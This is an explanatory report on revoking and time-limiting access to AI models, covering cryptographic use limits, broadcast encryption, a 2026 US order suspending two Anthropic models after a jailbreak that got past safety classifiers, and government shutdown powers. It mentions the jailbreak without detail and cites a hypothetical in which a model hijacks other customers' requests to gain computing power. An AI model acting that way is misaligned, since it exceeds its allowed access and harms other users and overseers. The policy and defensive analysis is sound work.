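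Their construction builds on garbled circuits, an older technique from the computer scientist Andrew Yao. In simplified form it works as follows:

1. The developer rewrites the program as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and OR, joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1.
2. For each wire, the developer picks two random keys, one that stands for 0 and one for 1.
3. The developer encrypts each gate's results so that a user with one key for each input wire can recover one key for the output wire and no other.
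4. For each bit of the program's input, the developer puts the two matching keys in a one-time memory.
5. The user reads one key from each memory, according to the input she wants, and works through the circuit gate by gate until she reaches the answer.

The user can copy the circuit as often as she likes, but she has the keys for only one input, so every copy gives her the same answer. Copying fails as an attack because the part that changes, the set of keys still available, is stored in hardware she cannot copy. To allow 100 questions, the developer supplies 100 circuits and 100 sets of memories.

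The one-time memory is much simpler than a trusted execution environment, since it only has to hold two keys, release one and destroy the other. Goldwasser and colleagues hoped that this simplicity would make it easier to protect. It still has to withstand tampering by its owner, because someone who opened the memories and read both keys in each could run the program on any input, and might learn how it works.

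One-time programs need too much hardware and data to be practical for a language model. A question of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits long and would use up one one-time memory per bit. The circuit is a bigger problem. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each piece of text it writes. If each multiplication takes about 100 gates, and each gate takes 32 bytes to encrypt with modern methods, the circuit for one piece of text would fill about 26 terabytes. The developer would have to deliver a new circuit for every piece. One-time programs are more realistic for small tasks, such as letting someone sign a single document with another person's key. For AI models, the paper's lasting contribution is to show exactly what hardware must provide to enforce a use limit. A protected counter that the owner cannot turn back can provide it with far fewer resources,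 if the weights stay encrypted.

### What the provider can still withhold

After a leak or an open release, a provider cannot stop copies of a model from running, but it can deny users later versions, convenient hosting and legal permission to use it.

Withholding updates does nothing at first, because the old model keeps all its abilities, and someone who wanted it for one harmful project may never need a newer one. The loss grows over time. The field hospital's model would have no information about a drug approved after its training, although staff could add documents about it to their prompts. A company would fall behind competitors with newer models. Withholding updates can also do harm, because the holder misses safety fixes. If the charity's model turns out to give wrong doses for infants, the provider should want even a revoked copy to get the correction, or at least a public warning.

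Most people do not own enough computing power to run the largest models, so they need a cloud company to host them. Cloud companies can refuse to run a leaked model, and websites can refuse to distribute it. They can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and users routinely compress or retrain models anyway. A cloud company also may not look at what its customers run, and cannot easily do so if they use confidential computing. These refusals will stop people who download a model under its own name, but a careful user can disguise the model or buy a server to run it.

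The publisher's power to withdraw legal permission depends on the licence. Meta can terminate its Llama licence if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants copyright permission irrevocably as long as users follow its conditions. OpenAI could release its next model under different terms, but it could not withdraw permission for copies that people already have. People who obtain leaked weights never had a licence that the developer could withdraw. The developer can sue them under copyright or trade-secret law, though lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training process and not a human author sets the numbers.

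Withdrawing legal permission to use a model has the most effect on organisations with something to lose. A bank will usually stop using the model when its lawyers say so, because it has auditors, insurers and a public address, but an anonymous fraudster will keep using it. A legal notice can therefore end an honest organisation's use of an offline copy within days, without any technical control.

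### Keeping new versions from revoked devices

A provider that withholds updates from some customers still has to deliver them to everyone else. This is easy if each device logs in to collect its update, but harder if the devices are offline and updates arrive by courier or radio, because the provider then sends the same file to all of them. Broadcast encryption solves this by letting a sender encrypt one message so that every device can read it except those on a chosen list.

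Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published an efficient method in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001). A "stateless" device never has to change the keys it got at the factory. It can miss ten years of messages and still read the next one, without having to send anything back. This makes the method very well suited to a model on an isolated network.

The provider encrypts the new weights once, under a fresh key. It then puts several copies of that key at the front of the file, each encrypted for a different group of devices. Together the groups include every permitted device and no revoked one. The method is efficient because of how the provider chooses the groups. The devices are the leaves of a binary tree, in which every branch splits in two. Each group consists of all the devices under one branch except those under a smaller branch within it.

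Take eight devices, of which the provider wants to revoke numbers 1 and 3. Three groups cover the rest:

- devices 1 and 2, except 1
- devices 3 and 4, except 3
- all eight devices, except 1 to 4

The file therefore carries three encrypted copies of the key. In general, revoking r devices requires at most 2r − 1 groups, however many devices there are in total. For 100 revoked devices the maximum is 199 groups, but Naor and colleagues found in simulations that the average is nearer 1.25r, or about 125.

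Each device needs a key for every group that might include it. With 2^20 devices (about a million), that comes to roughly 4.2 million keys. The method avoids storing them by deriving keys from one another with a one-way function. A device holds a few starting values and calculates the key it needs by working down the tree. A device at the bottom of a tree with 20 levels lies under 20 larger branches. It stores one starting value for the smallest of these, two for the next and so on up to 20, which makes 210. One more key serves for the case in which nobody is revoked, for a total of 211. The general formula, for N devices, is:

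½(log₂N)² + ½ log₂N + 1

A device can use its starting values to compute keys only for groups that include it. A revoked device cannot work back up the tree to compute the keys for other groups, and even if all 100 revoked devices pooled their keys, they could not read the message.

The table compares this with two simpler methods for 2^20 devices and 100 revocations. In the middle method, which the same paper describes, each group is a whole branch.

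| Method | Encrypted keys in the message | Keys stored on each device |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each device | 1,048,476 | 1 |
| Whole branches | About 1,336 at most | 21 |
| Branches with a smaller branch taken out | 199 at most | 211 |

At 16 bytes each, 199 keys take up about 3.2 kilobytes, while a separate key for every permitted device would take about 17 megabytes. The difference hardly matters for delivering new weights, which may themselves fill 100 gigabytes, but it matters a great deal for renewing offline permissions over a slow channel. Ignoring overhead, the FM channel that Schulman and colleagues used could send 199 keys in about a minute but would need more than three and a half days for the 17 megabytes. A provider could broadcast a new daily decryption key to a million machines and leave out 100 of them, without any machine having to transmit.

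Film companies have relied on this kind of scheme for years. The copy protection on Blu-ray discs gives each player a set of keys, and new discs can be made unreadable to players whose keys have leaked. In 2007 people extracted keys from software players, and the organisation that manages the system revoked them. Those players then needed an update to show new films. The old keys still worked on discs already on sale, and other people soon extracted new keys.

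An AI provider would have the same difficulties. A device left out of the next version can keep running the old one, as with re-keying. And one permitted customer who extracts the new weights can pass them to all 100 revoked customers, so the devices must hide both their keys and the decrypted weights from their owners. Naor and colleagues also show how to trace leaked device keys. The provider tests a pirate device with specially made messages, narrows down which group's keys it contains, and then excludes those keys from later messages. Tracing fails if the pirates share the decrypted weights themselves, because the weights are the same for every customer and contain no device keys.

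## Cut-offs ordered by governments

A government that wants to stop a commercial AI model usually has to order a company to do it, and the order works only as quickly and selectively as the company's controls allow. The main example so far is the US order of June 12, 2026, after which Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

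### How the order came about

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it for defence.

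Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the other leading models.

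| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's written directive arrives |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
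| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

A few websites say that Fable 5 came back on June 18, but Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that it was still offline.

Accounts also disagree about the 90-minute deadline. Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models looks increasingly* ties it to the written directive. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) places it in a phone call more than four hours earlier, and Herrera and Nolan also put it before the directive. The earlier time is more likely, because neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a deadline and the second describes the directive as taking effect immediately. If Axios' source is right, the 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm with both models still running, and officials then turned their request into a legal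 order.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the directive, which required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern.

### How fast the cut-off was

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 pm and returned an error at 9:59, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. His access disappeared between one attempt and the next, so the cut-off itself was probably quick. The company seems to have spent most of that time deciding what to do and arguing with the government. Axios reports that Amodei and other staff were still talking to officials after learning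 that the controls were coming.

Anthropic announced the suspension before carrying it out. At 9:01 pm, Willison had already read the announcement and Fable 5 still worked for him, so users had almost an hour's warning. The warning let honest customers finish a task or switch to another model, but it would also have given a foreign spy time to ask any remaining questions. A provider that is cutting off somebody dangerous should withdraw access first and explain afterwards.

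Willison's request failed, with a message suggesting that he use Claude Opus 4.8. A program written to call Fable 5 by name would have stopped working until someone edited it. Anthropic could have sent those requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, as it now does when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5. However, some customers would object to a switch made without notice, because a hospital or a bank, for example, may have tested its software with only one model.

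### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic cut off every user because it could not check nationality in real time. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order restricted the models by both territory and citizenship. The order barred an American in Paris because of location and a French tourist in Boston because of citizenship, but a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States could have kept using Fable 5. A passport check would not have been enough, because Anthropic would also have needed to know each user's location and immigration status.

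Even that would not have been enough for business customers, because an API key does not show which employee sent a request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the restriction could also cover internal tools and automated agents that pass a foreign colleague's request to the model. Wilful violations of American export-control law carry up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to guess which users were foreign.

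Anthropic could cut off one customer without affecting the others when it had picked them individually, as it had for Mythos. Several weeks before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw an earlier version of Mythos from a global telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. The government suspected the customer of having ties to China. Other news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

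Access came back selectively for the same reason. Lutnick's letter of June 26 allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Ordinary users of Fable 5 had to wait until the government lifted the whole order. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own services, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

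Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's return mentions no nationality check. Unless the company has since built one, the same order would again cut off everybody. The alternative is to record the citizenship of a very large number of people in case a government someday asks for it, which carries the privacy risks of any identity check.

Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice the company could only withdraw the models or refuse. Over the two weeks after the order, Anthropic trained a classifier that, according to its own tests, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time while leaving the rest of the model available.

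### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also said the jailbreak meant Fable 5 could be used as a cyber weapon. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

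Officials had other reasons for concern. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called the administration. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including the telecommunications company.

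Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government cannot switch off.

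Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis of the settlement.

If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's report alone did not justify the suspension, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have done the same work with a weaker model. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they cover only the tasks in the report. They do not rule out the possibility that someone could have used the same trick to obtain something more dangerous, though the government has published no evidence that anyone did. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both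 the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to argue that the old safeguards had failed badly enough to justify emergency action.

Anthropic also doubts that any company can build a model that nobody can jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell below the standard Mythos had set. The official's reply addresses Anthropic's objection about releases in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report.

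### Who should decide

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the directive, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government have the power to stop a deployment if an independent assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

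The protection matters because Anthropic was already suing the government over its supply-chain label. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. His reaction does not prove that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility, but outsiders could not check because the department sent a private letter and published no reasons.

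Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks who evaluated the model, whether the department tested other models against the same standard, and which official could restore access. It also asks whether Anthropic received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

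A very dangerous jailbreak might not leave time for a hearing. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the suspension lapse after, say, 14 days unless they persuade a court to extend it. The government would have to justify each further extension.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no hearing or appeal. Customers also get no right to a warning.

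Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed its own criteria for judging the severity of a jailbreak. These are how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, since eight other models could do the same. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A shared scale would give officials and companies more specific points to debate in the next emergency, but it would not bind the government.

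### What the suspension cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but nobody appears to have published an estimate of the harm the cut-off did to them. The harm was probably limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and because Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order against a model that companies had used for a year would have done far more damage.

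Some customers still had problems. Greenberg Traurig singles out companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model and may therefore have switched to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on June 23. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day cut-off fits poorly into standard contracts, because it is much longer than the outages that service credits cover but may be too short to justify ending the agreement.

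The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, including debugging. Anthropic says it will try to reduce these mistakes.

The order alarmed friendly governments. Anthropic was already keeping its models from America's adversaries, so most of the foreigners the order newly excluded were in friendly countries. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reports concern among European and Canadian leaders that American rules could cut off their projects arbitrarily. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said that the European Union needed its own AI. At the G7 summit in France on June 17, with Trump present, Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

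The order gave these governments another reason to run models on their own computers. If the United States uses the power often against hosted models, it could end up with fewer foreign users it can cut off.

The government can avoid some of these harms by acting before a model is released. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so no other users had access that could be revoked. Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. As Spencer Fane notes, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. But a company that has seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product may not feel free to decline a request for early access.

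### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations based on it. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send these letters without first publishing a proposed rule for comment. According to Just Security, it had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

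A chip physically leaves the country, but Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers while its users received only text. The rules do treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Brazilian colleague, the law deems her to have exported it to Brazil. The difficulty for the government is that this rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that answering a prompt is a release, for three reasons:

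- A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.
- The department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.
- The department has treated cloud computing as a service that falls outside the regulations.

The government could answer that a user can learn a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. With enough work, engineers can recover something like a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export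 either.

Rozenshtein describes another legal theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, since most of the model's answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify the wider ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

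The provisions the department chose add to the doubt. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and the four House members asked whether the department had followed that provision's consultation process. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", but Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

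The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House passed in January 2026, could settle the question by extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The weakness of the legal argument did not slow the cut-off in June, however. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within five hours, because the penalties for disobeying could have been severe and a lawsuit would have taken months.

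The order would have had much less effect on copies outside Anthropic's control. A licence requirement applies to new exports and transfers, so it would not by itself oblige a foreign customer to delete weights it had lawfully received. The customer would have needed a licence to receive an update, and might have needed one to pass its copy to anyone else. Such an order would affect openly published weights even less, because the regulations generally exempt published software.

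### The European Commission's power

The European Union has the kind of written procedure that Anthropic asked for. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the American order.

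A case about a dangerous model could go through several steps:

1. A panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission to a possible risk.
2. The Commission requests documents from the provider.
3. It evaluates the model, either itself or through experts, and can demand access to it for the purpose.
4. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
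5. If this does not resolve the problem, the Commission requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

The provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. This procedure is much fairer to the provider than a phone call with a 90-minute deadline, but it is also much slower. If the Commission took even a month over the first four steps, the technical delay of a few minutes at the end would hardly matter.

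The Act also distinguishes between new and existing copies. It defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a product back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. These definitions are for systems, but presumably they guide what the terms mean for models too. If the medical charity had the same model on laptops at a clinic in Greece, a withdrawal would stop the provider from supplying more copies, while a recall would require it to try to disable the ones already there. Neither could stop an offline laptop before its permission expired, or make people delete open weights they had downloaded.

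### British and Californian proposals

As introduced in November 2025, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their computer systems endangered national security. The government did not write it as a way to recall AI models. But unlike an order to a developer, an order to a data centre or cloud company can stop a hosted copy of an open-weight model that the developer does not control, though it would not stop a copy on someone's laptop.

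In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to write down the conditions for doing so. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop a customer's work.

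The bill required companies to have the switch ready but did not give officials a general power to use it, though the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Such a law would have made little difference to Anthropic in June 2026, since the company could already stop both models. It had no way to stop them for only some people, and the bill did not require one.

Developers of open-weight models had objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to models that the developer still controlled. Developers could then comply, but they could also escape most of the requirement by publishing the weights. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller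 ones proved just as dangerous.

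## Setting the length of offline permission

The best length for an offline permission depends on how much harm an hour of misuse would do, how much harm an hour without the model would do, how often the machine loses contact, and how often a revocation is a mistake.

### The four inputs

The harm from misuse depends on what the model can do and how fast it works. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a software flaw into a working attack, while the best models need minutes or hours. An hour's misuse of such a model could therefore do great harm, while a stolen translation model does almost none in that time.

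This harm shrinks as a model ages. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), expects that open-weight models may match today's frontier models within 9 to 12 months, after which a thief gains little by keeping the stolen model. A provider could therefore start with a short offline term and lengthen it as the model ages.

Losing a model tends to do more harm the longer it has been available, because more people come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before customers had built much on either.

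The risk of disconnection varies widely, from an office with two internet lines to a ship out of contact for weeks. Mistaken revocations are the hardest input to estimate, partly because a revocation can be right in general but wrong for a particular customer. The June 2026 order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. More orders may follow. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes three bills introduced in Congress between late July and late September. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, is meant to force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage.

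### Weighing them against each other

Let H be the harm from an hour of misuse and S the harm from an hour without the model. In an average year, suppose that a machine has:

- n outages that last longer than its permission
- m mistaken revocations that last longer than its permission
- j justified revocations that the holder evades by staying offline

Adding an hour to the permission gives the honest user one more hour of service in each of the first two cases, and gives the wrongdoer one more hour in the third. The extra hour is worth adding if

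S × (n + m) > H × j

As the permission gets longer, fewer outages outlast it, so n falls until the two sides are equal. The table assumes one outage a week, one mistaken revocation every 50 years and one evaded revocation every 100 years. It uses the same two outage patterns as the earlier calculation and ignores the time since the last renewal.

| Harm from an hour of misuse, compared with an hour without the model | Best term if outages average 4 hours | Best term if one outage in 20 comes from a group averaging 72 hours |
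|---|---|---|
| 10 times as great | 26 hours | 10 days |
| 100 times as great | 16 hours | 70 hours |
| 1,000 times as great | 7 hours | 7 hours |

Long outages matter a great deal when misuse is fairly mild but hardly at all when it is very harmful, so the provider of a dangerous model needs to know less about its customers' connections than the provider of a harmless one.

More frequent mistaken revocations can make the best term much longer. If they happened every 10 years instead of every 50, the best term in the top row would be long enough to outlast a mistaken revocation, even one that lasted for weeks. This is true whenever m/j is at least H/S.

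Nobody has good figures for these rates, and the harm per hour is not constant. A thief with a model that writes attacks may do most of the damage on the first evening, so shortening the offline permission from seven days to one might prevent little of it. A hospital may cope without its model for an hour but not for a week.

### If the June suspension had reached offline copies

The June controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Suppose customers had run the model on their own machines, with permissions the machines renewed daily, and that Anthropic had stopped all renewals on June 12.

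| Length of permission | When machines would have stopped | Time without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Within 1 day | 17 to 18 days |
| 7 days | After 6 to 7 days | 11 to 12 days |
| 14 days | After 13 to 14 days | 4 to 5 days |
| 30 days | Never | None |

If the order was a mistake, the 30-day permission gives the best result, because no honest customer would have noticed the suspension. The 7-day permission would have given customers most of a week to prepare, but they would still have been without the model for more than half of the suspension.

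If the danger was real, the 30-day permission would have made the order useless the whole time it was in force. Suppose a foreign intelligence service needed four hours with the model to produce each working attack. It could have produced 36 to 42 attacks before a 7-day permission expired, and 174 to 180 before a 30-day one expired. The shorter term would have prevented about three-quarters of the attacks, but about 40 attacks could still do serious damage.

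The term also limits how long a machine can run with outdated safeguards. Anthropic trained a better classifier during the suspension and could have required customers to install it before renewing their permission. A machine with a 7-day permission could not have resumed work without the new classifier, but a user with a 30-day permission could have put off installing it until July 12.

The table assumes that a machine keeps working until its current permission ends, even if the provider has refused to renew it. If the software stopped as soon as it received a signed refusal, connected customers would have lost Fable 5 within a day under any of these terms. Only disconnected machines would have kept it, including any deliberately taken offline. A customer who wants protection from mistaken orders therefore needs a contract under which a refusal does not shorten the current permission.

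### How banks limit offline card payments

Banks have long faced a similar choice, because shops sometimes need to accept cards when they cannot reach the bank. Under EMV, the international standard for chip cards, the card and the shop's terminal can apply several limits:

1. The terminal has a "floor limit". It sends any payment above this amount to the bank for approval.
2. It also sends some smaller payments to the bank at random, so a thief cannot be sure of avoiding a check.
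3. The card counts its payments and remembers the count at its last contact with the bank. The difference shows how many it has made since then.
4. When this number passes a lower limit, the terminal tries to contact the bank but can still accept the payment if it fails.
5. When the number passes an upper limit, the terminal declines the payment unless it can reach the bank.

If the floor limit is £30 and the card allows six offline payments in a row, a thief can spend at most £180 before needing the bank's approval. European rules similarly limit contactless payments without a PIN. Each payment can be up to €50, and the bank must ask for a PIN once payments since the last check exceed either €150 in total or five in number, depending on which the bank counts.

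An AI provider could copy the two limits. A machine with a 7-day permission might start warning its owner after two days without a renewal and stop working after seven, which would give an honest user five days to fix the connection.

Other parts of the card system apply less well to AI. A bank knows the most it can lose on six small payments, but an AI provider cannot calculate the most harm that six answers could do. A card thief also has to use a shop's terminal and usually cannot take it offline, whereas someone who steals a laptop can switch off its wireless.

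### Shorter terms for dangerous capabilities

A provider can give dangerous functions a shorter permission than ordinary ones, as with the earlier laptop that loses functions in stages. If Fable 5 had run offline with a 30-day permission for ordinary work and a 1-day permission for finding software flaws, customers would have lost the disputed capability within a day and kept the rest throughout the suspension. This would have worked fairly well whether or not the order was a mistake.

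Separating ordinary capabilities from dangerous ones is difficult. If one model provides both, a classifier on the customer's machine has to sort requests by the permission they need, and a jailbreak can make a dangerous request pass as an ordinary one. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. The same margin would make tiered permissions safer, but some routine debugging would stop working for honest programmers after a day offline. Two models with separate keys would be more secure, if the provider can train one that lacks the dangerous skill.

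Users could abuse this design by disguising requests or splitting them into harmless-looking parts. The provider could also abuse it by labelling its most profitable features dangerous, to make customers check in and be billed every day.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When the main permission ends, the machine could switch to a weaker model that needs no renewal. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts require safety-critical customers to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also warn that limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback in some settings, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

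Security specialists gave similar advice after the June suspension. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggests that companies combine frontier models with older and open-weight ones, and cloud services with models run on their own premises. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that banks outside the United States are diversifying their providers because they fear another sudden withdrawal.

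Official advice is less practical. The European Systemic Risk Board warns that relying on a few AI companies outside the EU creates a geopolitical risk, and wants measures to give Europeans access to new models. It does not explain how a bank should keep working if it loses access to a model. ENISA reports that the organisations it consulted want Europe to develop its own models, but this would take too long to help a hospital that loses access next month.

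A fallback model can also be too capable. Anthropic found weaker models that could write the exploit behind the June order, so a security firm or an attacker could have switched to one of them without losing anything on that task. A thief can keep a stolen fallback forever, so the provider should choose one whose theft it could accept. Customers should watch for a provider that supplies a deliberately poor fallback to make them renew. They can check by working with only the fallback for a day every few months.

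### Emergency codes

A provider can give a customer secret codes that each extend a permission once. The permission contains a hash of each code, so the machine can verify a code without a connection. A protected counter prevents anyone from using the same code twice. A code of 64 characters is short enough to read out over a radio.

Suppose the medical charity's field hospital has a server with a 24-hour permission, and head office holds three codes that each extend it by 72 hours. If the satellite link fails, head office can keep the server running for 10 days. A thief who takes the server can use it for at most 24 hours. A 10-day permission would help the hospital just as much, but it would also let a thief use the server for up to 10 days.

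Codes, like a passphrase, do not protect against misuse by the charity itself, so the revocation delay in that case is the full 10 days. An employee could also sell a code, or staff could routinely use codes instead of repairing the link. The charity can reduce these risks by splitting each code between two managers, and the provider can ask for an explanation before replacing a used code.

### Who can revoke, and with how much warning

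O'Brien and colleagues discuss systems that let any one of several people stop work, such as the cord that workers on Toyota's production line can pull. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night to get more computing power. The chief executive and head of information security are asleep, so the leader of the security team shuts the model down alone, as the company's written plan allows.

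This makes revocation fast, but one careless or malicious person can cut off everyone. Requiring several parties to agree to a revocation prevents that but makes revocation slower. An offline machine might accept a renewal from the provider, an independent trustee or the customer's regulator, like a chip that accepts a licence from any of several governments. Card networks do something similar when a bank's computers fail, approving payments on its behalf within limits the bank has set. But the provider, trustee or regulator could then each keep renewing a dangerous user's permission, perhaps for a bribe. If all three were in one country, its government could order them all to refuse renewals.

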